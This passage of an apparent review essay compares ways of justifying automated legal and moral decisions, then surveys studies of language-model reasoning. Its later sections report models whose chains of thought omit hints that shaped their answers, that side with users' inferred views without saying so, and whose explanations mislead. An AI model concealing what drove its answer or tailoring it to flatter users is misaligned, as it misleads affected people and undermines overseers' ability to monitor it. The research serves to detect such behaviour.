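Another approach avoids this by using the precedents themselves to make the prediction. Kristijonas Čyras and colleagues developed a way to do this with an argumentation framework built from past cases. One such system did better on the Mushroom data than a neural network and a decision tree, but this is a modest result, since several ordinary classifiers label every mushroom correctly. *Technical Report on the Learning of Case Relevance in Case-Based Reasoning* (2023) continues this work by having the system learn which past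 cases are relevant.

Čyras's method doesn't record which side a feature favours, and Prakken and Ratsma show that this can leave the most helpful precedent out of the explanation. In the trade secrets example, the method's explanation would justify the finding of misuse without mentioning the deception case. The defendant would learn how the system decided, but less about why the finding was right.

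## By which criteria can these accounts be compared?

A proof, a successful dialogue, a trace of rules and a matching precedent can all justify the same decision, but each leaves the person affected with something different to complain about. Eight criteria cover most of these complaints, and each rules out a kind of bad answer:

- *True facts and valid norms.* The company may not rely on a wrong date in its records or on a law that parliament has repealed.
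- *Support for the conclusion.* "We processed your data unlawfully, and we take privacy seriously" may be true, but no duty to erase the data follows from it.
- *Minimality.* The company may not bury its reason in forty pages of privacy policy.
- *Contrast with the expected alternative.* If the customer expected the company to keep her data under their agreement, the company may not ignore the agreement.
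- *Answers to objections.* The company may not stay silent about a law that seems to require the opposite, even if the customer has never heard of it.
- *Stability.* The company may not give an answer that a fact it never checked could overturn.
- *Intelligibility.* The company may not send a formula of the kind that the Court of Justice found inadequate in CK's case.
- *Contestability.* "Our specialists reviewed your file and found erasure necessary" is easy to understand, but the customer can't check or dispute it.

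If the facts or norms are wrong, or don't support the conclusion, the company hasn't justified the erasure. An answer that fails only the other criteria may still be correct, but it may be of little use to the person who asked.

### Good premises and critical questions

In informal logic, the study of arguments in ordinary language, the philosopher Trudy Govier requires the premises of a good argument to be acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and, taken together, sufficient for it. Henselmans and colleagues point out that irrelevant premises can never be sufficient, but acceptable and relevant premises may still be insufficient. If the company says it is erasing the data because it has a new logo, it has given no reason. If it says it has erased similar data for other customers, this is relevant but not sufficient, because those erasures may have been mistakes.

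Govier calls a premise "acceptable" if the person being addressed could reasonably accept it. Derek Allen (2013) contrasts this with the view that premises must be true. Suppose the customer remembers ticking a consent box, and the company tells her, truthfully, that her consent was invalid. She has no good reason to accept this until the company shows her what was wrong with the form. A company that wants to justify the erasure *to her* therefore needs premises that are true and acceptable.

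It is harder to say when premises are sufficient. *On a Consequence in a Broad Sense* (Šuster, 2018) describes cogency, the quality that Govier's conditions define, as a loose concept. Sensible people can disagree about whether premises are enough, whereas a proof either works or doesn't.

Douglas Walton's work makes the test more specific. He and his colleagues catalogued about sixty *argumentation schemes*, which are common patterns of reasoning, and gave each a list of critical questions about where it tends to go wrong. The company's argument fits the scheme for arguing from an established rule:

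- *Premise:* An established rule requires companies to erase data that they have processed unlawfully.
- *Premise:* Erasing this customer's data is an action of that kind.
- *Conclusion:* The company must erase this customer's data.

*Dialogue Types, Argumentation Schemes, and Mathematical Practice* (2020) gives three critical questions for this scheme, which in slightly simplified form are:

1. Does the rule require actions of a kind that includes this one?
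2. Might another established rule conflict with this rule or override it?
3. Is this an exceptional case, with extenuating circumstances or an excuse for not complying?

The customer can use the first question to ask whether the processing was unlawful and the second to bring up her agreement. With the third, she might say she needs the data as evidence in a lawsuit. She could ask all three without knowing any data protection law, whereas in van Berkel and Straßer's dialogue she needs a counterargument.

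According to Godden and Walton (2007), using a scheme successfully creates a presumption in favour of the conclusion and shifts the burden of proof to the objector. It matters what the objector then has to do. In *Enacting Social Argumentative Machines in Semantic Wikipedia* (2013), which applies Walton's schemes to online debates, raising a critical question blocks the conclusion until someone settles the question. On this approach, the customer could ask about other laws and the company would have to look for them. If she instead had to prove that an exception applied, she would often fail, because the company holds the records.

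Lumer, a philosopher at Siena, objects that many of Walton's schemes are fallacious by the standards of a theory concerned with knowledge. Walton's catalogue includes argument from popular opinion, for instance. A company could prove that most firms believe they must erase such data, but all those firms could have misread the law. Good answers to the critical questions therefore count for less when the scheme is weak.

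### The four accounts side by side

The following table compares typical versions of the four accounts, which overlap in practice. For example, Rotolo and Sartor build arguments out of rules and describe how to rewrite a precedent as two competing rules with a preference for one.

| Criterion | Deontic logic | Argumentation | Rule-based systems | Precedents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True facts and valid norms | takes both as given | takes facts as given, but allows disputes about which norms apply | take both as given | take past cases and their factors as given |
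| Support | a proof | an argument that survives all attacks | a rule that applies and that no other rule blocks | an earlier ranking of the same reasons |
| Minimality | part of the definition | possible, but replies to objections add length | a trace lists only the rules that fired | one case may be enough, but the choice of case can be arbitrary |
| Contrast | two facts that make the difference | a dialogue about the rival duty | the smallest change of facts that removes the conclusion | differences from a case with the opposite outcome |
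| Objections | a counter-model can refute a supposed duty | central to the method | only if the system displays exceptions | the other side can distinguish the case or cite another |
| Stability | not a main aim | only against arguments from the listed material | a program can test it, sometimes at great cost | a new factor may free the judge to decide differently |
| Intelligibility | short in words, but rankings of worlds are unfamiliar | resembles an ordinary dispute, but can become long | resembles a statute | easy to relate to, but the reader may have to infer the principle |
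| Contestability | the reader can see which premises to deny | the reader can attack the use of a norm | the reader can check each rule and condition | the reader can point to differences or challenge a recorded reason |

In plain words, three of these accounts would give the customer the following answers:

- *Deontic logic:* The law requires us to erase data that we have processed unlawfully. We processed your data unlawfully, although we could have processed them lawfully. We are still able either to erase them or to keep them.
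- *Argumentation:* We must erase your data because we processed them unlawfully. Your agreement doesn't change this, because it covers only lawfully processed data and we can't undo what we did.
- *Rules:* We must erase your data because we processed them unlawfully and they are not tax records.

Only the argumentation answer mentions the agreement, which is what she was asking about. The logic could also be used to contrast lawful and unlawful processing, but as a separate explanation. Its standard answer includes the statement that the company is able to keep the data. This is necessary for the proof, but she would probably find it baffling.

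The rule-based answer is the only one from which she learns about an exception. This is partly an accident of the example, since nobody gave the other two systems a tax law. The answer is also the *stable* explanation. (Precedents would matter mainly to a different question, whether the company erased the data without undue delay.)

None of the three answers contains evidence that the processing was unlawful, and a customer who believes she gave valid consent will want to see such evidence.

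### When the criteria conflict

An explanation that includes only what the conclusion needs will often omit what a sceptic wants to know. Rotolo and Sartor try to avoid this by defining one kind of explanation as the smallest set of arguments that supports the conclusion and defeats every argument that would defeat it. An explanation that meets this definition can still omit an obvious objection.

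Their example is a simplified version of Italy's pandemic rules. A disease is spreading and people are old, so many will die, the hospitals will collapse and a lockdown is obligatory. Another rule implies that few people will die because people have been vaccinated, but the rule about old people outranks it. Under their definitions, a weaker argument can't defeat a stronger one, so the explanation doesn't need a reply to the vaccination argument and leaves it out. Someone who asks "why a lockdown, if people have been vaccinated?" would also need to see the ranking.

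Stable explanations have the opposite fault. A stable explanation of a duty to erase would have to rule out every ground on which the GDPR lets a company keep data. For a customer who once bought a pair of shoes, most of the explanation would concern exceptions that obviously don't apply, and it would get longer whenever parliament added another.

A complete explanation can be even longer. If the same data fall under three grounds for erasure, and the company can establish each in four ways, the complete explanation joins twelve minimal ones with "or", and the customer is unlikely to read them all.

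Brevity can also make an explanation less accurate. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) describes this problem for methods that extract rules from a model. People find a few short rules easiest to understand, but such rules may misrepresent what the model does.

The best compromise depends on what the reader wants to do. An employee who has to *comply* with the duty needs a minimal explanation, the deadline, and a list of the data to erase. If the program can't reach a conclusion, she needs to know what is missing. The rule-based system in *A decision-support system applied to Law* (2026) then asks users for more information and indicates which information is most likely to help.

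A customer who wants to *contest* the duty needs a longer answer. It should include the contrast with the agreement, the facts the company relied on and the exceptions it considered. She doesn't need the complete explanation, but the company should tell her if the duty also rests on other grounds, or she may waste months disputing only one of them.

For someone auditing the system, completeness and stability matter more than brevity, because software can search a long record. *TRACE* (2026), a scheme for auditing AI agents, recommends recording which critical questions the agent answered, which it avoided and which defeated its argument. An auditor will also want to see contradictions that a customer could ignore. *A decision-support system applied to Law* says these contradictions most likely result from badly encoded rules or missing exceptions, and its system saves them for an expert to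 resolve.

A company can ease these conflicts by giving a short answer first and letting people ask for more. In *Human-centred explanation of rule-based decision-making systems in the legal domain* (2023), Zuurmond, Borg and colleagues developed such a method, in which the recipient's questions guide the explanation, and applied it at the Dutch Tax and Customs Administration. *Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning* (2022) proposes that users ask critical questions, including why something does *not* hold. But people have to know what to ask, so a company could print the three critical questions and its answers below its decision.

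### Is argumentation the best fit for law?

Prajescu and Confalonieri think a system that works with arguments and the attacks between them is well suited to explaining legal decisions, because it resembles what happens in court, where each side presents arguments and the judge decides between them. Such a system can also represent who has to prove what. They add that people would find even a thoroughly explained decision unfair if they had no chance to reply to it.

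Those are good reasons, but Prajescu and Confalonieri go further and claim that nobody can challenge explanations based on rules or examples, and that such explanations therefore fail to meet European legal requirements. That seems wrong. The customer can challenge the rule-based answer by showing that her data *are* tax records. The Court of Justice also thought it could be enough to tell CK how different data would have changed her score, which requires no argumentation framework. Prajescu and Confalonieri themselves describe HYPO, an early program in which one side cited a past case, the other contested it and the first replied.

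One of Prajescu and Confalonieri's own examples shows how easily an argumentation framework can go wrong. A blogger called Bob quotes a new book, and the publisher claims that he broke copyright law. Prajescu and Confalonieri list nine arguments and conclude that the publisher wins. But by Dung's definitions, both sides' claims fail and the dispute is left undecided. The publisher's main claim fails because Bob's argument that he named the book and its author attacks it, and nothing on the list attacks that argument. Bob's claim that he acted lawfully fails because he has no surviving answer to the argument that his article discouraged people from buying the book.

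The mistake probably lies in the list of attacks. In the Italian law that Prajescu and Confalonieri describe, naming the source is only one condition for quoting a book, so it shouldn't defeat the publisher's claim by itself. They say that the transparent structure of argumentation makes errors easier to find, and this one could be found by hand, but someone still has to check.

Ciabattoni and colleagues, who prefer logic, raise a different objection, which is that argumentation theory gives norms no "truth-functional semantics". The term is a little loose, since obligations in Åqvist's systems aren't truth-functional either. Whether erasing is obligatory depends on the ranking of worlds, not just on whether the company erases the data. Their point is that argumentation theory doesn't define what makes an obligation true or false. It therefore has no counter-models, which Ciabattoni and colleagues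 say are often the most effective way, and perhaps the only way, to show that an obligation does *not* hold.

Rotolo and Sartor define a contrastive explanation for a conclusion that fails as a smallest change to the facts that would make the conclusion justified. If a customer asks why a company has no duty to keep her data, the company can reply that it would have had this duty if it had processed the data lawfully. A program could also list every argument for keeping the data and show what defeats each one.

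Still, such a list is convincing only if the program has found all the arguments. With a counter-model, the customer's lawyer doesn't have to trust the search, because she can check the ranking herself, and the ranking settles whether the duty follows from those norms. A counter-model is less helpful when the question is which of two clashing valid norms should prevail, because Ciabattoni and colleagues' framework doesn't rank norms.

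Lawyers may not have to choose between these accounts. In *Legal Reasoning with Argumentation Schemes*, Gordon and Walton note that a legal case may require arguments from rules, precedents, policy, moral principles and evidence, and they present software that uses different models of argument together. In the erasure case, a rule creates the duty, precedents help decide what counts as undue delay, and an argument about the purpose of each law might settle a conflict with the tax rule.

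There is very little evidence about which format serves readers best. Prajescu and Confalonieri compare the formats by their features and leave empirical studies with lawyers and laypeople to future work. No study seems to have given lawyers or affected people the same decision in all four formats and compared the results. A useful study would plant a mistake in the decision and measure how many readers found it, since people can like an explanation without noticing the mistake.

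### A perfect argument from a bad norm

Suppose a statute requires phone companies to report customers who attend trade union meetings to the police. When a customer asks why the company reported her, it replies that the statute requires it to report customers who attend these meetings and that she attended one. Both premises are true, both are needed, and together they support the conclusion. If the statute has no exceptions, no further fact about her can overturn the conclusion. Courts may have decided every earlier case the same way.

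The requirement that norms be valid doesn't protect her if "valid" means only that the statute is in force, which is enough for a legal justification in Alexy's sense. Walton's three questions don't include whether the rule is a good one, although a constitutional right to join a union could count as an overriding rule if her country has one. Govier's condition of acceptability doesn't resolve this either, because the customer can reasonably accept that the statute exists and still deny that anyone should obey it.

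A designer could add the statute's purpose to the system, or a ranking of public order above freedom of association. The company could then give her a longer answer, but she could ask the same question about the ranking.

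## Must a justification report how the decision was actually reached?

Even a good argument from a good norm may have had nothing to do with the decision. The employee who deleted a customer's data because the server was full could still send the customer a correct legal argument for the deletion. Whether the customer should be satisfied with that argument depends on what she wants to use it for and how much of it she can check.

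### Judges and their motives

Babic and colleagues think a sound argument is enough to justify a decision, and they compare this to how appeal courts work. A federal appeal judge in the United States usually accepts the facts as the trial court found them and looks for legal errors in the trial judge's written reasons. She may suspect that he favours the police because he used to be a prosecutor, but her suspicion normally makes no legal difference.

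They also describe a judge deciding whether "navigable waters" in the US Clean Water Act includes wetlands. She may badly want to protect wetlands, but her readers can still test her interpretation by asking whether wetlands generally connect to rivers, whether boats have used them and what the drafters intended, since her wishes don't affect the answers.

The justification "We processed your data unlawfully, and the law requires us to erase such data" is equally sound whether a lawyer, a rule engine or a language model wrote it. A true account of how the decision was reached may also be impossible to get, which is one reason lawyers separate how a decision was reached from its justification.

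In a footnote, Babic and colleagues allow that an appeal judge would care about evidence that the trial judge took a bribe. The bribe probably matters even if the written reasons are sound, because appeal courts mostly leave it to the trial judge to decide which witnesses to believe, and he could write a plausible paragraph in favour of either side. The appeal court relies on him to try to find the truth, and a bribe shows that he didn't.

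Where an argument came from matters less when other people can check all of it. An outsider can check both premises of the argument for erasing the data, for example. But an employer with forty qualified applicants can write a respectable case for nearly any of them, so the other thirty-nine learn very little from reading the case for the winner.

### What LIME and SHAP deliver

Babic and colleagues are much less forgiving of programs that are supposed to explain a black-box model after the fact. Two leading ones are LIME and SHAP. Say a bank's model refuses Steve a loan. LIME builds a much simpler model that also refuses him. In this model, each factor adds or subtracts a fixed amount. LIME then reports the simpler model's weights, so Steve might hear that a higher income would have got him the loan. For another applicant, Stacey, LIME would build a simple model with different weights. Each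 simple model approximates the bank's model only near one applicant's case, just as a straight line follows a curve only near one point.

SHAP uses a method from game theory for dividing a joint cost. Suppose a taxi costs $10 for Alice alone, and adding Bob raises the fare by $10. For Bob alone it costs $15, and adding Alice raises the fare by $5. Each person's share is the average of what they add when they come first and when they come second, so Alice's is ($10 + $5)/2 = $7.50 and Bob's is ($15 + $10)/2 = $12.50. SHAP approximates the same kind of average for income, debts and the other inputs to the bank's model.

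According to Babic and colleagues, these programs are supposed to supply a motivating reason but don't, because neither shows how the model works. They don't supply a good normative reason either. Tom, a patient low in the queue for a kidney, might learn which factors moved him down. To know whether they *should* have, he needs a moral argument about need, chances of success and fairness, and a technical approximation doesn't reliably track these things. A justification at least doesn't create the same false expectation, since it isn't presented as a report of how the decision was reached.

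This is right about justification but slightly underrates the programs. Steve can use a line that is accurate only near his own case to see whether a slightly higher income would have changed the result, and the bank can check this by running the real model with the new figure. The Court of Justice thought this kind of information might be enough for CK, though it also required an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied".

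### When the stated reason didn't decide the case

The bank's letter might give Steve's income as the reason for the refusal when the model had mainly used his postcode. Postcodes can stand in for ethnic origin, so the letter may hide discrimination. It could also mislead his neighbour, who earns more, into applying and being refused too. Steve may prove that the bank had his income wrong and still be refused again because of his postcode.

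A defender of written reasons could reply that the letter contains a bad justification, because the bank lends to people with the same income elsewhere. That may be true, but Steve can't tell from his letter, and someone has to compare his case with others to find out.

A middle position doesn't require the bank to report how the model works, but does require it to be *bound* by the reasons it states. The decision would change if those reasons no longer held, and anyone else to whom they applied would get the same decision unless there was a relevant difference. If low income is the reason for refusing Steve a loan, he gets the loan once his income is high enough, whatever his postcode. A manager who says she hires on experience, and then does, meets this requirement even if something else led her to make the first hire.

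Babic and colleagues give the example of a hospital that treats the sickest patients first in a flu outbreak, notices that most of them are white, and switches to treating the poorest. A patient turned away for not being sick enough and then for not being poor enough has a fair complaint, even though each refusal had a respectable reason and the treated patients may now be racially balanced overall. Babic and colleagues think the hospital should at least disclose the switch and give a reason for it.

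The requirement needs care when a decision has several sufficient reasons. If Steve's debts alone would also have led to a refusal, correcting his income would not change the decision, even though his income was a real reason for it. The bank can address this by stating both reasons.

### Changing the reasons or changing the facts

A tester can find out whether stated reasons bind a system by changing them. This works with language models that write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text known as a chain of thought. In the erasure case, the tester could stop the model partway, change "the processing was unlawful" to "the processing was lawful" and let it continue. If it still concludes that the company must erase the data for unlawful processing, the written reason wasn't what produced the verdict. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes how Lanham and colleagues did something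 similar with Claude models in 2023. They cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes and paraphrased it, and found that the answer depended on the text far more in some tasks than in others. (A hybrid system whose rules draw the conclusion passes this test by design, at least for the facts that the rules receive.)

The tester can also check the stated reasons without seeing inside the system. She alters the customer's record, works out what decision the reasons imply for the new version, and compares that with the system's actual decision.

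Each method misses something. A model might follow its written reasoning exactly but have written that reasoning because of the customer's surname. Changing the surname would reveal this, but only if the tester thinks to try it.

### Right answers on wrong grounds

In *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021) systematically changed the facts to see what neural networks had learned. They repeated a 1993 experiment by Bench-Capon that used a made-up welfare law, which pays the expenses of people visiting a spouse in hospital if they meet six conditions. Applicants must be of pensionable age (60 for women, 65 for men). They must also live less than 50 miles from the hospital if the spouse is an in-patient, or at least 50 miles from it if the spouse is an out-patient. The other four conditions concern contributions, marriage, absence from the country and savings.

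The networks learned from invented cases labelled with the correct outcome. Steging and colleagues then tested them on ordinary cases, and on special cases in which the applicant met every condition except possibly the one about age or the one about distance. These are the results for the simplest network:

| Training cases | Ordinary cases right | Age cases right | Distance cases right |
|---|---|---|---|
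| 2,400 ordinary | 99.0% | 52.1% | 50.1% |
| 50,000 ordinary | 99.8% | 60.2% | 64.4% |
| 50,000 in which each rejected applicant fails one condition | 99.6% | 98.5% | 97.2% |

After training on 2,400 ordinary cases, the network was about as accurate as a coin toss on the age and distance conditions. It could ignore both because rejected applicants in the ordinary cases failed about four conditions on average. A thirty-year-old usually also had too much money or too few contributions, so the network could reject her without learning anything about age.

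A lawyer could have written a flawless justification for almost every ordinary decision this network made, citing the applicant's age where it was relevant. But no one reading those justifications would have learned that the network mishandles a thirty-year-old who meets all the other conditions. Training the network on cases where a single condition made the difference helped much more than adding data, which helped only a little.

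Steging and colleagues found the same problem with real law, the Dutch rules on when someone must pay for damage. The rules turn on ten yes-or-no facts, so there are 1,024 possible cases. Networks trained on sets of 500 cases, which covered about a third of the possibilities, were right 98 to 99 percent of the time. The test then isolated cases where every other condition for liability held but the act could not be imputed to the person. The network with three layers wrongly found a duty to pay in 87.5 percent of them. (The accuracy reported for the whole test, 91 to 94 percent, implies a lower error rate, between about half and three-quarters. That is still very poor.)

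Their method is to measure accuracy first, then test the system on cases that people who know the law have designed to isolate each condition. This is good at finding conditions the system has missed, but it won't reveal an extra factor the system uses, such as a postcode, unless somebody already suspects it.

The same doubt applies to language models' moral judgments. Huang, Kwak and An (2026) note in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* that accuracy alone can't show whether a model reasoned from principles or agreed by coincidence.

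### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Unlike Steging's networks, which gave no reasons, a language model will produce reasons for almost anything. Turpin and colleagues tested such reasons in 2023 by planting misleading cues in questions, such as an answer attributed to an expert. Young reports that the cues systematically influenced the models' answers, but the written reasoning didn't mention them.

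Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where the hint had influenced the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of those cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length is not a sign that the reasoning discloses what influenced the answer.

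Young tested 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on 498 questions with the same six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. Among answers influenced by a hint, the share whose reasoning mentioned it ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent across models. Training method and model family predicted this share better than model size did. Three ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so small differences between such studies mean little.

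A person affected by a decision usually sees only the final answer, which can leave out influences that the reasoning mentions. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases from 12 models in which a hint influenced the answer. In 55.4 percent of them, the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer, and in another 11.8 percent it appeared in neither. Someone reading only the answers would have seen no sign of the hint in about two-thirds of the cases.

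*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) uses scenarios that are closer than exam questions to disputes about what someone ought to do. In one, a county board votes on resettling Afghan refugees, and the model can tell the user's politics from the user's message or from material that a software tool returns, such as emails. Other scenarios reveal whether the user is a utilitarian or believes in strict moral duties. Across 5,100 samples and 15 open-weight models, Gema and colleagues measured how often a model sided with the user without stating in its reasoning that it had decided to suit them. Every model did this more often when the preference came through the tool, by 3 to 21 percentage points. Instructing the models to name their sources narrowed the gap on seven models and widened it on four.

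These figures probably overstate the problem. Each question had two sides, so some answers will have matched the user's view by coincidence, with no decision to record. If preferences from a tool had less influence, there would be more such coincidences, which could explain part of the gap.

*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) reports a more encouraging result, that eleven models tended to write out their use of a hint even when they could have used it silently. However, *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes a finding by Mirtaheri and Belkin that a model's internal state, before it has written any reasoning, predicts whether it will use a hint. The prediction was as good as that of another language model that read the whole chain of thought. This suggests that some of what decides the answer comes before the reasons, though it doesn't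 prove that the reasoning is a rationalisation.

### Do the reasons predict the next decision?

A study by Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, comes closest to testing whether stated reasons bind a model. It covers 18 models and 7,000 pairs of similar questions, on matters such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. A model answers the first question and explains its answer. Five other language models then predict its answer to the second question, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

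(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if the predictors are right 70 percent of the time without the explanation and 79 percent with it, the explanation removes 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, for a score of 30 percent. The 18 models scored between 11 and 36.5 percent. Their own explanations also helped more than those by other models that had given the same answer, even stronger ones. So the explanations contained some information about the model that an outsider couldn't guess.

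However, between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next answer wrong. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it drove straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to drive straight, and explained that with equal numbers it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When Mayne and colleagues swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men. Philosophers have defended the principle it cited, and anyone who read only the first answer could have found the explanation respectable.

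One pair of answers is weak evidence of bias, because the model answered each question only once and its answers may vary by chance. But Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same dilemma. In the income predictions, misleading explanations involved education and occupation more than sex or race. Mayne and colleagues think models mostly struggle to describe how they use the most relevant facts, rather than covering up prejudice.

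### Who needs faithful reasons?

Someone who only wants to know whether a verdict is correct doesn't need the justification to report how it was actually reached. A court deciding whether a company must erase a customer's data can check the facts, the rule and the exceptions, whether or not the program reached its verdict the same way.

People who have to plan need the system's reasons to constrain its future decisions, but they don't need a full account of how it works. Steve's neighbour, for example, can decide whether to apply if the bank's stated reasons reliably predict what it will do.

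For someone contesting a decision, whether the justification must report how the decision was actually reached depends on who hears the complaint. A court that considers the matter afresh can overturn the decision if the stated reasons fail, regardless of how it was reached. If the complaint goes back to the same model, Steve has to know what would change the model's output, or he will correct his income figure and lose again.

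Faithfulness matters most when people are looking for discrimination, and when the norms leave the decision-maker a lot of choice, as in hiring. But an auditor checking for discrimination shouldn't rely on the model's own account, since a chain of thought that never mentions a postcode is weak evidence that the model ignored it. She will learn more by changing the postcodes of a few thousand applicants and rerunning the model.

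## How good are the justifications that language models give?

A language model can reach the right moral verdict on bad grounds, just as Steging's networks got most benefit decisions right while mishandling the age limit. In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish moral *performance*, producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral *competence*, producing them based on morally relevant considerations. The two are hard to tell apart because a model may imitate reasoning without understanding it, which Haas and colleagues call the *facsimile problem*.

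Suppose someone asks a model whether Ana should miss lunch with her friend to help a relative, and it answers that she should because the relative's need is urgent. The urgency may have led to the verdict, but the model has also learned from many stories in which family comes before plans with friends, and it might give the same answer if the relative only wanted company. Haas and colleagues recommend both tests that could confirm a model's competence and adversarial tests designed to disprove it. UAB, co-author Joshua May's university, quotes them as saying that proof of competence is probably the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale.

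Few tests have checked for such proof. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, find that evaluations put too much emphasis on accurate verdicts and too little on the quality of the reasoning. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, add that the usual test cases highlight the morally relevant features. According to MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, models beat people with no special training on such cases, but several models did worse when the relevant features were buried in other detail. Real complaints, such as letters to a council, usually don't highlight the important facts either.

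Skill in other fields doesn't reliably predict how well a model reasons about moral questions either. Scale AI's *MoReBench* scores the reasoning that models write out on 1,000 morally ambiguous scenarios, and the results were largely uncorrelated with scores in mathematics and coding. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) describes the recent conclusions of research in this area as broadly pessimistic.

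### Defending a verdict under questioning

Hard dilemmas have no agreed answers to mark a model against. Henselmans and colleagues therefore let each model reach any verdict it likes and score how well it can defend that verdict. They took 200 dilemmas from the part of a benchmark called MoralChoice in which neither option is clearly better. Their test has four phases:

1. The model gives a verdict. The researchers separate the reasoning it wrote beforehand from the justification it presents to the reader.
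2. A judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, identifies the main argumentation scheme in each of the two texts and adapts the critical questions for that scheme to the dilemma.
3. The model answers the questions, once for its reasoning and once for its justification.
4. Two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, score the answers by Govier's conditions, first one by one and then as a whole.

If a model says Ana should miss lunch because family matters more than a meal, the questions might include whether she could help her relative another way. A model that tells her to keep her promise can score just as well if it answers its own questions properly.

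The nine models produced 3,389 usable defences, which makes 6,778 sets of scores from the two judges. A defence fails if it doesn't meet one of the conditions at all. This happened in 18.2 percent of the scored cases, and two models were responsible for two-thirds of the failures:

| Model | Defences that failed | Dilemmas where reasoning and justification used different schemes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.0% | not measured |
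| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 3.3% | 21.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4.3% | 21.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 7.5% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3% | 20.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 11.3% | 23.0% |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 12.8% | 33.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 50.6% | 42.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.8% | 37.5% |

The models almost never gave irrelevant answers, and their claims were usually reasonable. When they failed, it was because their reasons weren't sufficient. The defences with the weakest grounds were nearly as long as those with the strongest (a median of 738 words against 767), so longer answers wouldn't have helped. The weak ones used more words like "might" and "perhaps" (about 1.3 per hundred words, against 0.9 in the others). Models rarely contradicted or abandoned their verdicts outright (2.1 percent). More often, they weakened them when questioned.

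That isn't always a fault. If a model tells Ana to go to her relative and then, when questioned, says it depends on how urgent the need is, its second answer makes a weaker claim but is probably better. The scoring records only that the model narrowed its claim, and Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that it can't distinguish a fair concession from an evasion. They add that conceding a point is a legitimate step towards agreement when the other person can accept or reject the justification. Claude's failure rate is therefore poor evidence that it reasons worse than Qwen, since it may just concede more often.

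Henselmans and colleagues conclude that their results count against a strong version of the facsimile hypothesis, on which a model that only matches surface patterns would break down as soon as someone questioned the steps of its argument. The models didn't break down, but a model could learn to answer critical questions from examples, just as it learned to write arguments. The test never changes the facts of a dilemma to see whether the verdict changes too, so it measures how well a model can argue for a verdict but doesn't show what produced the verdict. Henselmans and colleagues also cite related work in which the same models failed to keep their moral verdicts coherent when acting as agents.

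### The reasoning and the public version

For all eight models that allowed the comparison, the polished justifications scored lower than the rough reasoning. The differences were small, mostly between 0.02 and 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the relevance of individual answers didn't differ significantly.

A possible cause is that models list trade-offs and risks while reasoning but leave them out of the justification they give the user. Another is that the test favoured the reasoning, because a model had access to both texts when defending its reasoning but only to the justification when defending its justification. Henselmans and colleagues couldn't rule this out.

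The change of scheme matters more to someone who has to rely on the reasons. The reasoning weighed an action against values in about 72 percent of cases, compared with 67 percent for the justifications, while arguments from consequences doubled from about 8 to 16 percent. A model might reason that Ana owes her relative loyalty but tell her that the relative will suffer if she doesn't come. If a neighbour could help just as well, Ana could wrongly expect the model to say she needn't go, when it might still advise going out of loyalty.

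Some of these changes may be due to how the texts were classified. A single judge had to name the most prominent scheme in each text, and a text that appeals to both loyalty and suffering could be classified under either.

That judge was Claude, which was also one of the models being tested and one of the two scorers. Henselmans and colleagues find it reassuring that GPT-5.4 and Claude judged the reasons in Claude's defences insufficient about equally often overall. However, two scorers can reach similar totals while disagreeing on individual cases, and these two disagreed about whether the defence had failed in 29 percent of Claude's cases. A human reviewer settled those disagreements.

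The researchers couldn't score GPT-5.4's reasoning because OpenAI encrypts it, and for Claude and Gemini they had only the providers' summaries, which may misrepresent the original reasoning. Llama often ignored the required format, so the judges scored its entire response as reasoning. All the models with a built-in reasoning mode ran at a low effort setting. The test didn't include the newer models that Anthropic and OpenAI have since released.

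### Lofty reasons and ordinary choices

A model could defend its argument well and still choose something the argument doesn't support. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) report in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* that some models do this consistently, and call it *moral decoupling*. They put six classic dilemmas to 13 models: four versions of Qwen3, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3.1 and R1, GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 3.3 70B, and Ministral 8B. In one dilemma, a man called Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug he can't afford for his dying wife.

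Language models then sorted the answers into the six stages of moral development described by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg. People think about punishment and self-interest at stages 1 and 2, other people's expectations and rules at stages 3 and 4, and abstract principles such as human rights at stages 5 and 6. Kasat and colleagues put 86 percent of the models' answers in the top two stages, compared with about 20 percent for people. Reasons and choices were fairly closely associated overall (Cramér's V was 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1), but some models gave reasons from stage 5 or 6 for choices that Kasat and colleagues placed at stage 3 or 4. The largest mismatches were in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B.

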